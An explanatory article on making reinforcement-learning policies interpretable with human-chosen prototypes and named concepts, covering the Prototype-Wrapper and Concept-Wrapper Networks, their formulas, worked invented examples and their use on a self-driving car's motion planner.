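# Explaining reinforcement-learning policies with human-defined concepts and example situations

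## What a policy is and what an example-based explanation shows

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. An agent, such as a program that plays a video game or drives a car, observes its situation, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and arrives in a new situation. Training adjusts the agent to maximize its total reward over time. The result is a policy, a learned function that turns what the agent observes into an action. In current systems this function is usually a deep neural network with many thousands or millions of numbers, and nobody can tell by reading them why the car just braked.

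One response to this problem is to explain a policy through examples and concepts. Engineers keep most of a working policy but replace its last stage with one that compares the current situation with situations that people have chosen and named. This comparison both determines the action and explains it. For example, a car brakes because its current situation resembles one of the named situations. *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes* (Kenny, Tucker and Shah, 2023) introduced the Prototype-Wrapper Network (PW-Net), which uses individual stored examples. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) extended it to the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), which uses named kinds of situation, and tested CW-Net in a real car. *Nature* published the CW-Net work in September 2026,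 according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*.

### A racing car and a stored bend

*Prototype-Wrapper Network (PW-Net)*, a copy of the code's readme on the software index Ecosyste.ms, describes the method's standard illustration, a racing car in a driving simulation. The developers defined a few driving actions in advance (turn right, turn left, accelerate, brake) and chose stored situations to represent them. In the illustration, PW-Net scores the car's current situation as highly similar to the examples for turning left and accelerating, and those two matches produce the car's action. To understand why the car turned, a person can compare the current view with a stored picture of a left-hand bend and see a number for the strength of the match.

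The black-box policy is the original trained policy, before anyone adds an explanatory layer. Nearly all of it is an encoder, the part of the network before the final layer, which turns an observation into a list of numbers called the latent representation. The encoder may produce nearly the same list for two views that differ in thousands of pixels if they require the same driving. It may also produce very different lists for two views that look alike to a person.

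A prototype is a stored example situation with an action attached to it. The encoder turns both the prototype and the current situation into lists of numbers, so a computer can measure the distance between them. The similarity score rises as that distance shrinks. A concept is a human-named kind of situation, such as "approaching stopped vehicle". It covers many examples and has no single picture.

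The wrapper is the new final stage, which acts through prototypes or concepts. Engineers train it on a frozen encoder, whose weights stay fixed during the training. The encoder and wrapper together make up the wrapped policy. This is a new policy that imitates the black-box policy, and the explanations describe the new policy rather than the black-box policy itself.

### Why the final layer and the saliency map are not enough

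An ordinary policy network already ends in a layer simple enough to write on one line, so the need for a wrapper is not obvious. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, give that line as

$$\pi_{bb}(s) = W f_{enc}(s) + b$$

Here *s* is the observed situation, *f*<sub>enc</sub> the encoder, *W* a table of weights and *b* a list of constants. The value for "steer left" is a weighted sum of the entries in the latent representation, perhaps 0.8 times entry 17, minus 0.3 times entry 42, and so on. All of this can be inspected, but entry 17 has no name, and training never required it to match anything a person would recognise. It may rise for all of left-hand bends, grass at the edge of the screen and a certain speed. A wrapper keeps this readable last step but changes its inputs, so that a weight now multiplies the similarity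 to a left-hand bend.

A more common remedy is the saliency map, a heat map laid over the image to mark the pixels that mattered most for the action. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, counts 32 works that explain actions this way. Greydanus and colleagues (2018), for instance, blur a small patch of the image, run the policy again and record how much the output changes. They repeat this across the image to produce the map. Other methods trace the output back through the network's gradients, or take the map from an attention module, a component that gives some regions more weight than others.

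Such a map shows where the relevant evidence lay, but not what role it played. Saulières reproduces one from the game Ms Pac-Man for a policy that moves right. It highlights the character and the pills along the right-hand path, but not the symbol for a spare life. This rules out some bad reasons for the move, but the policy could have learned either to seek pills or to follow the corridor where they happen to be. For the racing car, a bright patch on the inside edge of the bend could equally be a cue to steer or a cue to slow down.

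Some evidence suggests that this gap matters to people. In *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) measured participants' mental models, meaning their beliefs about why the agent acted as it did and what it would do next. Participants scored significantly better than those given no explanation only when they saw saliency maps together with reward bars, which break down the reward that the agent expects from an action. However, this combination placed a disproportionate mental load on participants, and in some situations those who saw it predicted the agent's next action worse than everyone else. Adding more information to a saliency map therefore does not reliably fix the problem.

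### Where the idea comes from

Justifying a decision by pointing to a precedent is much older than deep learning. Case-based reasoning, from classical artificial intelligence, solves a new problem by retrieving a similar past case and adapting its solution. Roger Schank's *Dynamic Memory* (1983) inspired this approach with a psychological theory of how being reminded of an old event by a new one helps people understand and learn. Eoin Kenny and colleagues trace CW-Net to this tradition, and Kenny and Mark Keane had earlier surveyed "twin systems", which pair a neural network with a case-based reasoner to explain the network by example. Example-based explanations of policies take their form from this work, presenting a past situation together with the action that belongs to it. They also share an ambiguity about the example's role, because the retrieved case produces the answer in a classical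 case-based system but accompanies an answer the neural network has already given in a twin system.

Li and colleagues (2017) removed the ambiguity for images by moving the comparison inside the network. According to Vamshi and Yang's summary, the classifier learns prototypes in the space of latent representations and classifies a new image by its distance from each of them. Given a handwritten 6, it compares the image with 15 prototype digits and classifies it as "6" because the prototypes of sixes are close. The prototypes are points in latent space, so the network needs a decoder to turn them back into images. Chen and colleagues (2019) then built ProtoPNet, which compares parts of images instead of whole ones and can show the training image that a matching part comes from. Both systems are relevant to policies because they showed that a network can use similarity to prototypes to compute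 its output. PW-Net applies this approach to actions instead of labels, using prototypes that people choose.

Kim and colleagues (2018) introduced concept activation vectors, which relate a network's latent representations to human concepts. A researcher collects images that show a concept, such as stripes, and images that do not, and fits a simple classifier that separates their latent representations. The concept's vector is the direction across the classifier's boundary towards the striped images. Without altering the network, the method then calculates how strongly a prediction would respond if the latent representation moved a little in that direction. The lesson for policies was that a trained network's latent representation may contain recognisable concepts even though its individual entries have no names, and that people can look for those concepts after training. The method still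 measures the network from outside, because the network does not use the vector to compute its answer.

A concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, first predicts a set of human-named concepts and then predicts its answer from those concepts. If it gets a concept wrong, a person can correct the value by hand and see how the answer changes. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2023) developed a post-hoc version, which adds the bottleneck to an already trained network. Kenny and colleagues describe their method, CW-Net, as PW-Net scaled up with motifs from the bottleneck literature. This lets the car display that it is stopping because it has recognised a stopped vehicle ahead. Vamshi and Yang point out that concept methods typically need a vocabulary fixed beforehand or specially annotated data, and that they don't give a non-expert a concrete example to compare with the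 current scene.

### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

An explanation can satisfy its audience and have nothing to do with the policy. Saulières describes work by Ehsan and colleagues in which people wrote an explanation for each situation-action pair, and the researchers trained a model on these texts. The model learned to write explanations like those a person would give, but nothing in the procedure makes them reflect the computation that selected the action.

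Saulières reports the terms fidelity, for how closely an explanation matches the decision process, and persuasibility, for how well it satisfies users. An explanation can have the first without the second. For example, the final layer of a black-box policy, written out in full, describes the last step exactly but does not convince users. Researchers can test persuasibility only by asking people, and 55 of the 238 works that Saulières places directly within the field include a user study.

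Causal faithfulness, a stricter notion than fidelity, is central to wrappers. An explanation is causally faithful if the policy computes its action from the quantities given in the explanation. Kenny and colleagues argue that CW-Net meets this standard because its new last layer receives only the concept values, so the decision must be based on them. They also built a parallel version, in which the black-box policy still drives the car and a concept classifier takes the same latent representation as input. A driver would see much the same display in both versions, but changing the value for "approaching stopped vehicle" could change the car's action only in CW-Net.

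Kenny and colleagues accept that the parallel version may be less faithful, but add that explanations of this sort are often faithful anyway. They support this only indirectly, by citing the two papers that introduced LIME and SHAP. These are general methods for estimating how much each input feature influences an output, and neither paper tested concept displays in a driving policy.

An explanation can be causally faithful and still be wrong about the road. If the display names a stopped vehicle where there is none, the explanation is faithful as long as the value for that concept rose and made the car brake. Such explanations are arguably the most valuable, because they expose a mistake that would be hidden in a more plausible account. Kenny told MIT News that explanations in high-stakes settings must not mislead people and that causal faithfulness provides "certain guarantees". Those guarantees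 apply to the concept values, not to whether the values are correctly named.

### One decision or the whole policy

The picture of the left-hand bend is a local explanation, meaning that it explains one action at one moment. A global explanation describes the policy as a whole, for example through a decision tree that imitates it or a selection of revealing moments from its behaviour. Saulières finds 176 works that explain policies, 90 that explain single actions and only 13 that explain sequences of actions.

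A wrapper's explanations are local, with some global content. Its prototypes and weights do not change between decisions, so a person can list them once and know which examples count towards which action. But the list does not describe the policy's behaviour, because the encoder determines which situations score highly on which prototype, and the encoder is as opaque as before.

Saulières distinguishes two families of explanations for single actions. Feature importance (54 works) covers saliency maps and other ways of marking the parts of a situation that mattered to the action. Expected outcomes (31 works) covers explanations that justify an action by its likely results, such as a future situation or reward. An explanation based on resemblance to a stored example belongs to neither family. It shows a passenger what kind of situation the car has matched, but does not predict what would have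 happened if the car had not braked.

In their abstract, Kenny and colleagues call PW-Net "interpretable-by-design", while Vamshi and Yang class it as post-hoc, meaning that the explanation is added after training. Both descriptions are defensible, since the first refers to how the wrapped policy computes its actions and the second to when engineers add the wrapper. In Saulières's scheme, a surrogate is a second, understandable policy that imitates an opaque one. A wrapped policy also learns by imitation, but it then replaces the original policy, which an ordinary surrogate does not. A common concern about surrogates is that they may act differently from the original when it matters. With a wrapped policy, the explanation applies to the policy that chooses the actions, so the concern is instead whether that policy performs as well as the one it replaced.

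*This State Looks Like That* (2026) presents ProtoSAC, an agent that learns its prototypes during reinforcement learning instead of imitating a black-box policy. Each prototype represents a cluster of situations and has its own distribution of actions. The agent acts on a mixture of these distributions, weighted by how similar the current situation is to each prototype. In the continuous-control tasks tested, ProtoSAC matched the standard version of the same algorithm. Such an agent has to be trained from scratch, whereas a wrapper can be added to an existing policy.

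## How a Prototype-Wrapper Network turns similarity into an action

To build a PW-Net, engineers replace the last layer of a trained policy, with its weights *W* and constants *b*, with a wrapper attached to the frozen encoder. Kenny and colleagues describe the resulting agent as "forced to use human-friendly prototypes in its decisions". It has to use them because only the similarity scores reach the new final layer. Any other information about the road in the encoder's output can affect the action only by changing a score.

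### A separate projection for each prototype

The wrapper does not compare raw latent representations. Borzillo, Ragno and Capobianco, in *Understanding Deep RL agent decisions*, go through the architecture step by step before they modify it. A small learned function, the projection, first turns the latent representation *z* into another list of numbers, and every prototype has a projection of its own:

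$$z_{i,j} = h_{i,j}(z)$$

The index *i* stands for an action and *j* for one of its prototypes. In the racing task, the stored left-hand bend and the stored stretch of straight road each have their own projection.

The network uses separate projections because a latent representation mixes many kinds of information. In the encoders that Vamshi and Yang used, it has around 100 entries. Suppose some entries vary with the curve of the road and others with the car's speed, and the stored example of a left-hand bend shows the car at full speed. Comparing all 100 entries would give a low score to the same bend taken slowly, although the steering should be much the same. The projection for the left-hand bend can keep the curve and drop the speed, while the projection for braking keeps both.

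The stored example has to go through the same projection as the current situation, because a distance between two lists makes sense only if they have the same length and each entry has the same meaning in both. The prototype *p*<sub>i,j</sub> in the formulas below is the example after projection. The example never changes, and neither does its latent representation if the encoder is frozen, but its projected position moves whenever training adjusts *h*<sub>i,j</sub>.

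Accounts of the projections differ on one point. Borzillo and colleagues call each of them a linear layer, whereas the code's readme on Ecosyste.ms calls them MLPs, multi-layer perceptrons, which are small neural networks in their own right. The choice affects what "close" means. A linear layer multiplies *z* by a table of weights *H* and adds constants. The constants cancel when one projected list is subtracted from another, which leaves

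$$\lVert h(z) - h(z_p)\rVert^2 = \lVert H(z - z_p)\rVert^2$$

where *z*<sub>p</sub> is the example's latent representation. Such a projection can stretch some directions of the latent space and flatten others, but it does so in the same way everywhere. An MLP can also bend the space, so that a difference in speed counts for a lot near one kind of bend and for nothing near another. With either version, two situations are similar when a learned measure makes them so, and a person looking at the two pictures may disagree.

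### From a distance to a score

PW-Net takes its similarity formula from ProtoPNet, the image classifier of Chen and colleagues:

$$\mathrm{sim}(z_{i,j}, p_{i,j}) = \log\left(\frac{d^2 + 1}{d^2 + \varepsilon}\right)$$

Here *d* is the distance between the projected situation and the projected example, log is the natural logarithm, and *ε* is a very small positive constant. With *ε* = 0.00001, a perfect match (*d* = 0) scores log(1/*ε*), or about 11.5. Without *ε*, the formula would divide by zero for a perfect match. As the distance grows, the fraction falls towards 1 and the score falls towards 0 without becoming negative.

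Between those ends, the score changes sharply among close matches but hardly at all among distant ones. For close matches, each tenfold reduction in squared distance adds about 2.3 to the score. For poor matches, the score is roughly 1/*d*², so a squared distance of 100 gives 0.01 and one of 200 gives 0.005.

Later papers define *d* imprecisely. Vamshi and Yang define it as *z*<sub>i,j</sub> − *p*<sub>i,j</sub>, which gives a list of differences because both terms are lists of numbers. Borzillo and colleagues print the square of the same difference without the bars that would mark a length, though they describe scoring "the distance". Only a single distance between the two lists fits the rest of the method, because the final layer has one weight, and so needs one score, for each prototype. The similarity function of ProtoPool, a relative of ProtoPNet, supports this reading. Borzillo and colleagues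 print it with the bars, as log(1 + 1/‖*z* − *p*‖²), and PW-Net's formula reduces to this when *ε* is zero.

An invented example shows how much the score depends on how the formula is read. If the projected lists have two entries, which differ by 0.08 and 0.06, the squared distance is 0.0064 + 0.0036 = 0.01 and the score is 4.61. Applying the formula to each entry separately would give scores of 5.06 and 5.63, which add up to 10.68. With 50 entries the distortion would be far worse, because every entry that matched would contribute up to 11.5, however much the others differed.

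### Three actions, with invented numbers

The final layer multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the products for each action:

$$a'_i = \sum_{j=1}^{M_i} W'_{i,j}\,\mathrm{sim}(z_{i,j}, p_{i,j})$$

*M*<sub>i</sub> is the number of prototypes for action *i*, and the prime marks quantities of the wrapped policy. The wrapped policy's last layer has no added constants, unlike the black-box policy's.

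In an invented paddle game with three actions (up, stay and down), the network has one prototype for each action, weights of 1 and *ε* = 0.00001. The wrapped policy takes the action with the highest total score. At the first moment, the ball is high on the screen, and the squared distances to the three prototypes are 0.01, 1 and 10. The score for "up" is log(1.01/0.01001), or 4.61. The scores for "stay" and "down" are 0.69 and 0.10, so the paddle moves up. The table shows what happens as the ball drops.

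| Ball's position | Squared distances (up, stay, down) | Scores (up, stay, down) | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.01, 1, 10 | 4.61, 0.69, 0.10 | Up |
| Level with the paddle | 4, 0.25, 2 | 0.22, 1.61, 0.41 | Stay |
| Low | 12, 2, 0.1 | 0.08, 0.41, 2.40 | Down |

With equal weights and one prototype per action, the policy takes the action of the nearest prototype. The logarithm doesn't affect this choice, because a smaller distance always gives a higher score. The policy switches from "up" to "stay" when the two distances are equal.

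The shape of the curve starts to matter once an action has several prototypes. Suppose "up" has two prototypes, both at a squared distance of 0.5, and "down" has one at 0.2 and one at 10. The two prototypes for "up" score 1.10 each, a total of 2.20, while those for "down" score 1.79 and 0.10, a total of 1.89. The paddle therefore moves up, even though the nearest prototype belongs to "down". If that prototype had been at 0.001 instead of 0.2, its score of 6.90 alone would have exceeded the total for "up", and the paddle would have moved down. A display that showed only the best-matching picture would be misleading in the first case, because the picture would belong to an action that the policy did not take.

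A situation may resemble none of the prototypes. If the squared distances in the three-prototype game are 100, 110 and 120, the scores are 0.0100, 0.0090 and 0.0083. The policy still picks the largest score and moves the paddle up, as it did when that score was 4.61. Only the size of the scores shows that there was no real match, which is a good reason to show them along with the picture.

### Steering, accelerator and brake

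The racing task has three continuous outputs: steering between −1 and +1, an accelerator value and a brake value. The car can steer and brake at once. The prototypes for turning left and turning right share the steering output. Because similarity scores cannot be negative, one of these prototypes needs a negative weight so that the car can steer both ways.

Borzillo and colleagues describe the last step for their own variant on the same task. They pass the steering total through the tanh function, which maps any number to the range from −1 (left) to +1 (right). They pass the accelerator and brake totals through a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The example below combines these functions with hand-set weights and, again, invented distances.

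| Prototype | Squared distance | Score | Output and weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn | 0.8 | 0.81 | Steering, −1 |
| Right turn | 5 | 0.18 | Steering, +1 |
| Accelerate | 2 | 0.41 | Accelerator, +1 |
| Brake | 20 | 0.05 | Brake, +1 |

The steering total is 0.18 − 0.81 = −0.63, which tanh turns into −0.56. The car steers left at a little over half the full range, with the accelerator at 0.41 and the brake barely on at 0.05.

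If the road ahead straightens and the squared distance to the left-turn prototype grows from 0.8 to 5, the two turns have equal scores, which cancel, and the car goes straight. Two equally high scores would also cancel. Zero steering can therefore mean that the situation resembles neither turn or both, and a person would have to look at the individual scores to know which.

Continuous outputs also change what a score measures. In the paddle game, only the order of the scores mattered. Here, with a weight of 1 and no added constant, the score for "accelerate" is the accelerator value. To press the accelerator to 0.3, the wrapper has to place the situation at a squared distance of about 2.86 from the example. The brake can never reach exactly zero, because no score does, and bringing it down to 0.01 takes a squared distance of about 100. So a low score for "brake" on a fast straight need not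 mean that the two scenes are unlike in general, since the projection has to produce a low score there to keep the car moving.

### What training changes

Training adjusts only the projections. The encoder stays frozen, and people set the prototypes and the final weights by hand before training begins.

Freezing the encoder keeps what the black-box policy learned about which differences between situations matter. Choosing the prototypes by hand, which Borzillo and colleagues do for interpretability, ensures that each is a real situation a person can recognise. They say the hand-set weights regulate how the prototypes relate to the actions. If training could alter those weights too, it might give the left-turn prototype some influence over the brake, or even reverse the sign of a weight if that fitted the data better, and the prototype's label would no longer match its effect. With the weights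 in the table above, the car steers left only when the left-turn score exceeds the right-turn score.

In Borzillo and colleagues' own variant, Shared-PW-Net, by contrast, training both learns the prototypes and assigns them to actions. In the racing task, one learned prototype was used for both steering left and accelerating. That may well reflect how the car drives, but it makes the picture harder for a passenger to interpret.

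Because so much is fixed by hand, only the projections are trained, and they are large. For example, if the latent representation has 100 entries and each linear projection maps it to 50, each projection has 5,050 adjustable numbers, and four prototypes need 20,200. The black-box policy's discarded last layer, with three outputs, had 303. A person can read the wrapper's four scores and four weights, but the scores depend on projections that are much larger than the layer the engineers removed.

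The wrapper is trained to imitate the black-box policy. First, the policy acts in its environment for some number of steps. Vamshi and Yang store each step as a pair, the latent representation and the action the policy took. Because the encoder is frozen, each image has to pass through it only once. The instructions for PW-Net's code are likewise to run one script to collect the data and then another to train the wrapper.

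For each recorded pair, training compares the wrapper's action with the black-box policy's. If the black-box policy set the accelerator to 0.30 and the wrapper, at a squared distance of 2, produces 0.41, the output is too high because the situation is too close to the "accelerate" example. Training then changes the projection slightly to increase the distance towards 2.86, where the two outputs would agree. The same change also moves every other recorded situation relative to that example, so the final projection is a compromise among thousands of such corrections. In a task with discrete actions, the wrapper only has to give the highest score to the action that the black-box policy chose.

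Vamshi and Yang ran this stage for ten passes through the data, using the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.01, and repeated it five times.

This procedure does not use the reward. Borzillo and colleagues call it both behaviour cloning and distillation, the standard name for training one network to reproduce another's outputs. They concede that it can carry over biased behaviour from the policy it copies. The copy is also inexact. In their comparison on the video game Pong, PW-Net earned a similar reward to the black-box policy but chose the same action only about 89% of the time.

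Vamshi and Yang see an advantage in this looseness. They argue that a wrapped policy can sometimes generalise better than the original, because comparison with representative examples brings its actions into line with human choices, while the black-box policy serves as "an additional input signal". That description does not quite match the formula, which has no term for the black-box policy's action. The black-box policy influences the wrapper only through the frozen encoder and the training targets. A few well-chosen examples may smooth out the original's errors, but a wrapper with four scores may equally be unable to reproduce some of what the original did well.

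### Where the prototypes come from

For two of the tasks, Car Racing and Pong, the observation is an image, and Kenny and colleagues used prototypes that came from a survey of people. A survey suits the method's aim because an example is useful as an explanation if people other than the engineers recognise it as a case of, say, turning left or braking, and asking people is the direct way to find out. However, a survey is harder for others to repeat. Vamshi and Yang write that they could not faithfully reproduce the surveyed prototypes, and for these two tasks they kept PW-Net's published results instead of computing new ones.

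In other tasks the observation is a list of physical quantities, such as positions, angles and speeds. The observation contains no image to show in a survey, and few people could say which list is typical of "push the left hip forward". For these tasks, Vamshi and Yang describe a procedure that starts from the action instead. They define a canonical action, in which the output of interest is 1 or −1 and all the others are 0, and use the closest sample in the recorded data as the prototype.

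For a walking robot with four motors, the canonical action for driving the first motor forward is (1, 0, 0, 0). Suppose the recording contains one moment when the black-box policy's action was (0.93, −0.05, 0.10, 0.02) and another when it was (0.80, 0.30, 0, 0). The squared distances from the canonical action are about 0.02 and 0.13, so the situation at the first moment becomes the prototype. (These numbers are invented too.)

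In the survey, people choose which situation calls for an action. The canonical procedure instead finds a situation in which the black-box policy took that action and almost no other, whether or not people would consider the action sensible there. People contribute only a row of ones and zeros to the canonical procedure, so the word "human-friendly" in the title of Kenny and colleagues' paper fits the survey much better.

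Vamshi and Yang are inconsistent on this point. Elsewhere in the paper, they say that they used class means for Humanoid Standup and Acrobot, two tasks without hand-picked prototypes, and that this follows PW-Net's original treatment of a walking task and a moon-landing task. A class mean is the average of the representations of all situations with the same action. This average usually does not match the representation of any situation that occurred, so there is nothing to show the user unless someone replaces it with the nearest recorded situation, as the canonical procedure does from the start.

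Choosing prototypes by hand also becomes laborious as the number of outputs grows. Humanoid Standup, in which a simulated body gets up from the ground, has 17 continuous outputs. One prototype for each direction of each output would make 34, and Vamshi and Yang consider picking them by hand impractical without special tools or expertise. For this reason, later researchers, including Vamshi and Yang, have proposed several automatic methods.

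### What a user sees

The user gets a set of prototype images, each paired with an action, and a score for each image at any given moment. In their study with people, Vamshi and Yang used only the images. Participants saw the racing car's current view together with the prototype images and then judged whether the car would drive safely.

In Pong, one frame cannot show which way the ball is travelling. The policy that Borzillo and colleagues wrapped takes several consecutive frames as input, so they represent each prototype by four frames. For tasks whose observations are lists of quantities, a stored example is also a list, and someone has to draw the robot or lander in the position it describes before a layperson can understand it.

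With the scores and weights added, a user can recompute the last step. In the racing example above, they could start from 0.81 for the left turn and 0.18 for the right, calculate −0.63, and confirm that this leads to the car's steering of −0.56. They can also work out some of the changes that would have led to a different action. When the ball is level with the paddle, "stay" has a score of 1.61 at a squared distance of 0.25, so the paddle would have moved down if the squared distance to the "down" prototype had been less than 0.25.

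The user cannot recompute the distances, because they depend on the encoder and on thousands of learned numbers in the projections. Given a picture of a left-hand bend with a score of 0.81, the user cannot tell whether the match lies in the curve of the road, the grass beside it or the speed of the car. For the same reason, a player who knows how near the "down" prototype would have had to be cannot work out where the ball would have had to be on the screen.

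## How a Concept-Wrapper Network uses labelled concepts

PW-Net wraps policies that turn each observation directly into an action. A self-driving car has to plan several seconds ahead, so CW-Net instead wraps a motion planner, the module that decides the car's path and speed. The planner comes from the robotaxi company Motional, whose engineers developed CW-Net with researchers at MIT.

### A planner that scores possible futures

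A separate perception module turns the sensor data into a list of the objects around the car. The planner receives this list, the map and the route, but no camera images. A generator proposes about 146 trajectories, each a sequence of future positions and speeds. A neural network scores each one, and the car follows the highest-scoring trajectory until the planner runs again a moment later.

This design modifies DriveIRL, the planner that Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues tested in traffic on the Las Vegas Strip (*Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). Only DriveIRL's scoring is learned. Its generator produces trajectories that follow the route ahead at a range of constant accelerations, from hard braking at 5 metres per second squared to moderate acceleration at 1.5.

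Kenny and colleagues describe the scoring in three steps, which amount to

$$z_i = E(H(s), \tau_i), \qquad r_i = R(z_i), \qquad \hat\imath = \arg\max_i r_i$$

The encoder consists of *H*, which summarises the scene *s*, and *E*, which combines that summary with one candidate trajectory *τ*<sub>i</sub>. Its output, *z*<sub>i</sub>, is a latent representation of the scene and trajectory together. Each scene produces about 146 of these, one per candidate trajectory. The reward layer *R* converts each one to a single number, and the network selects the trajectory with the largest number.

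Kenny and colleagues trained this planner by inverse reinforcement learning on 80 hours of expert human driving. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for behaviour that earns it. The inverse method starts with behaviour and looks for a reward that would account for it. In Phan-Minh and colleagues' version, the rewards determine how likely each candidate is to be the one a human would drive:

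$$P(\tau^*) = \frac{\exp r(\tau^*)}{\sum_i \exp r(\tau_i)}$$

Here *τ*\* is the trajectory that represents what the human driver did. If three candidates have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. If the driver chose the second, training raises its reward relative to the other two.

The "reward" in this planner therefore measures how closely the car's driving resembles human driving. The planner did not learn by trial and error from points for arriving or penalties for crashing, as the racing agent in a simulator does. CW-Net's results in a real car come from a policy that imitates people, but the wrapper would also work with a policy trained by trial and error.

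It was also not Motional's best planner. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) calls it an earlier experimental version with "notable gaps". *TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's later planner, which keeps the learned scoring and replaces the generator. The paper explains that most of DriveIRL's candidates brake or accelerate too much for the scene, and that sometimes every candidate is unsuitable. A wrapper cannot fix this, because it only rescores the same candidates.

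### Concepts in place of the reward layer

DriveIRL's last step was fairly easy to interpret because it added up weighted scores for named features, such as the time to a collision, the speed limit and the sharpest change in acceleration. Phan-Minh and colleagues could remove a feature and retrain to see what effect it had. When they removed the time to collision, for example, the collision measure in their simulations rose from 0.001 to 0.055. In the planner that Kenny and colleagues wrapped, the reward layer instead receives *z*<sub>i</sub>, whose entries have no names.

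CW-Net removes this reward layer and puts two new parts in its place:

$$c_i = C(z_i), \qquad r'_i = R'(c_i)$$

The concept classifier *C* turns each latent representation into a list with one value per concept. The new reward layer *R'* computes a reward from that list, and the car again follows the trajectory with the highest reward. *R'* does not receive *z*<sub>i</sub>, so the encoder's information about the road can affect the choice only through the eight or ten concept values.

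The values start as logits, which can be any positive or negative number, and are converted to probabilities for display. Kenny and colleagues mention two standard functions for this, the softmax, which makes the probabilities of all concepts add up to 100%, and the sigmoid, which treats each concept separately. Their diagram shows 35% for "approaching stopped vehicle", 72% for "close to another vehicle" and 12% for "close to cyclist". These add up to 119%, so the diagram treats the concepts separately. This makes sense for driving, because a car can be close to one vehicle while it approaches another that has stopped.

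The dashboard shows only the chosen trajectory's concept values. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose there are three candidate trajectories and two concepts, and *R'* is a weighted sum with weights of 3 for "approaching stopped vehicle" and −2 for "close to another vehicle".

| Trajectory | Approaching stopped vehicle | Close to another vehicle | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake gently | 0.90 | 0.20 | 2.30 |
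| Ease off | 0.85 | 0.40 | 1.75 |
| Keep speed | 0.80 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

The car brakes gently, and the driver sees 90% for the stopped vehicle and 20% for the nearby one. The nearby vehicle had more effect on the choice to brake rather than keep speed, though the driver could wrongly conclude from the percentages that the car braked because of the stopped vehicle. The nearby-vehicle concept separates the two actions by 1.00 point of reward, while the stopped-vehicle concept is high for all three candidates and separates them by only 0.30. If the value for the stopped vehicle fell to zero for every candidate, the car would still brake gently.

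The choice depends on how the candidate trajectories' concept values differ, but the display shows the values for only one trajectory. With a more complicated reward layer, the overall level of the values could matter too, for instance if the layer gave nearness more weight when a stopped vehicle is ahead. In either case, a driver who wanted to know why the car braked instead of keeping its speed would need the concept values of both trajectories.

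### What the two losses ask for

Training changes only the new parts, *C* and *R'*, to minimize two losses at the same time. The scene encoder, the generator and the part that combines scene and trajectory stay frozen.

The first loss concerns the choice of trajectory. Kenny and colleagues use a cross-entropy loss, whose usual form is

$$L_{\text{choice}} = -\log \frac{\exp r'_{\hat\imath}}{\sum_k \exp r'_k}$$

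where *î* is the trajectory that the black-box planner chose. In the example above, the rewards of 2.30, 1.75 and 1.00 give probabilities of 54%, 31% and 15%. If the black-box planner also braked gently, the loss is 0.61. If it eased off, the loss is 1.16, and training adjusts the concept values and the reward layer to favour easing off. The target is always the planner's choice, even where the human driver did something better. CW-Net thus learns the planner's mistakes too, as it must if its display is to help anyone find them.

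The second loss compares the concept values with labels for the type of scene. If a scene carries the label "approaching stopped vehicle", the classifier should give that concept a high value. Kenny and colleagues used a focal loss, which reduces the weight of easy cases so that thousands of ordinary scenes do not drown out a few unusual ones. For the probability *p* that the classifier gives to the correct answer, it has the form

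$$L_{\text{focal}} = -(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p$$

Phan-Minh and colleagues set *γ* to 2 when they used the same weighting to train DriveIRL. With that value, a case contributes 1% of its ordinary cross-entropy loss if the classifier gives the right answer a probability of 90%, and 81% if it gives the right answer a probability of only 10%.

The two losses partly conflict. The labels describe the scene, and all 146 trajectories belong to the same scene. A classifier that matched the labels perfectly would therefore give every trajectory the same concept values and the same reward, leaving the planner no basis for choosing one. CW-Net can drive only if values such as the one for "approaching stopped vehicle" differ somewhat between trajectories, even though the stopped vehicle is equally present in all of them. These differences are a form of concept leakage, in which a concept's value carries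 information beyond what the concept's name means.

### The two concept lists and the size of the training set

Kenny and colleagues trained CW-Net with two lists of concepts. The first has eight: straight, right, left, stopped, slow, intersection, close and approaching stopped vehicle. Phan-Minh and colleagues had already tagged their driving data with these names, so the names probably come from the engineers' existing catalogue of scenes. The second list has ten concepts, including "close to cyclist".

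Judging by their names, about half of the concepts in the first list describe what the car is doing. A display that reads "slow" while the car is moving slowly is likely to be correct, but the driver learns nothing new from it. "Close" and "approaching stopped vehicle" are more useful because they describe something outside the car that could be a reason to slow down.

Useful concepts can also be rare. Phan-Minh and colleagues' dataset has 182,032 scenes of 11 seconds each, and a scene can have several tags. Of these scenes, 89.6% have the tag "straight", 29.4% "stopped" and 15.5% "intersection", but only 6.2% have "close". The labels are also only as accurate as the process that produced them. An automatic perception system annotated the vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists in this dataset after the drive, and the researchers treated its output as the truth.

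MIT News reports that the training set had 130 million "examples of scenes", but this figure probably counts pairs of a scene and a candidate trajectory. CW-Net evaluates each scene once for every candidate trajectory, and the preprint (the 2024 version of the work, released before publication in *Nature*) has between 70.5 million and 423 million such pairs, a range that includes 130 million. At 146 trajectories per scene, 130 million pairs would come from about 890,000 scenes, or three per second if they came from the 80 hours of driving used to train the planner. If the figure counted distinct scenes, 80 hours would have to supply about 450 per second, although CW-Net's training data may differ from the planner's. MIT News does not confirm that it counted pairs, but this reading would make the published figures compatible.

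The 146 pairs from one scene share the same road, vehicles and labels, so for training the classifier to recognise how the encoder represents a cyclist, they are much closer to one example than to 146.

### A version that only comments

In the parallel variant, the original reward layer *R* still chooses the trajectory, and the concept classifier only produces the display. The wrapper therefore cannot make the driving worse, and engineers could add a concept without testing the car's driving again. The classifier also avoids the conflict between the two losses, because it only has to match the labels and no longer has to help separate one trajectory from another.

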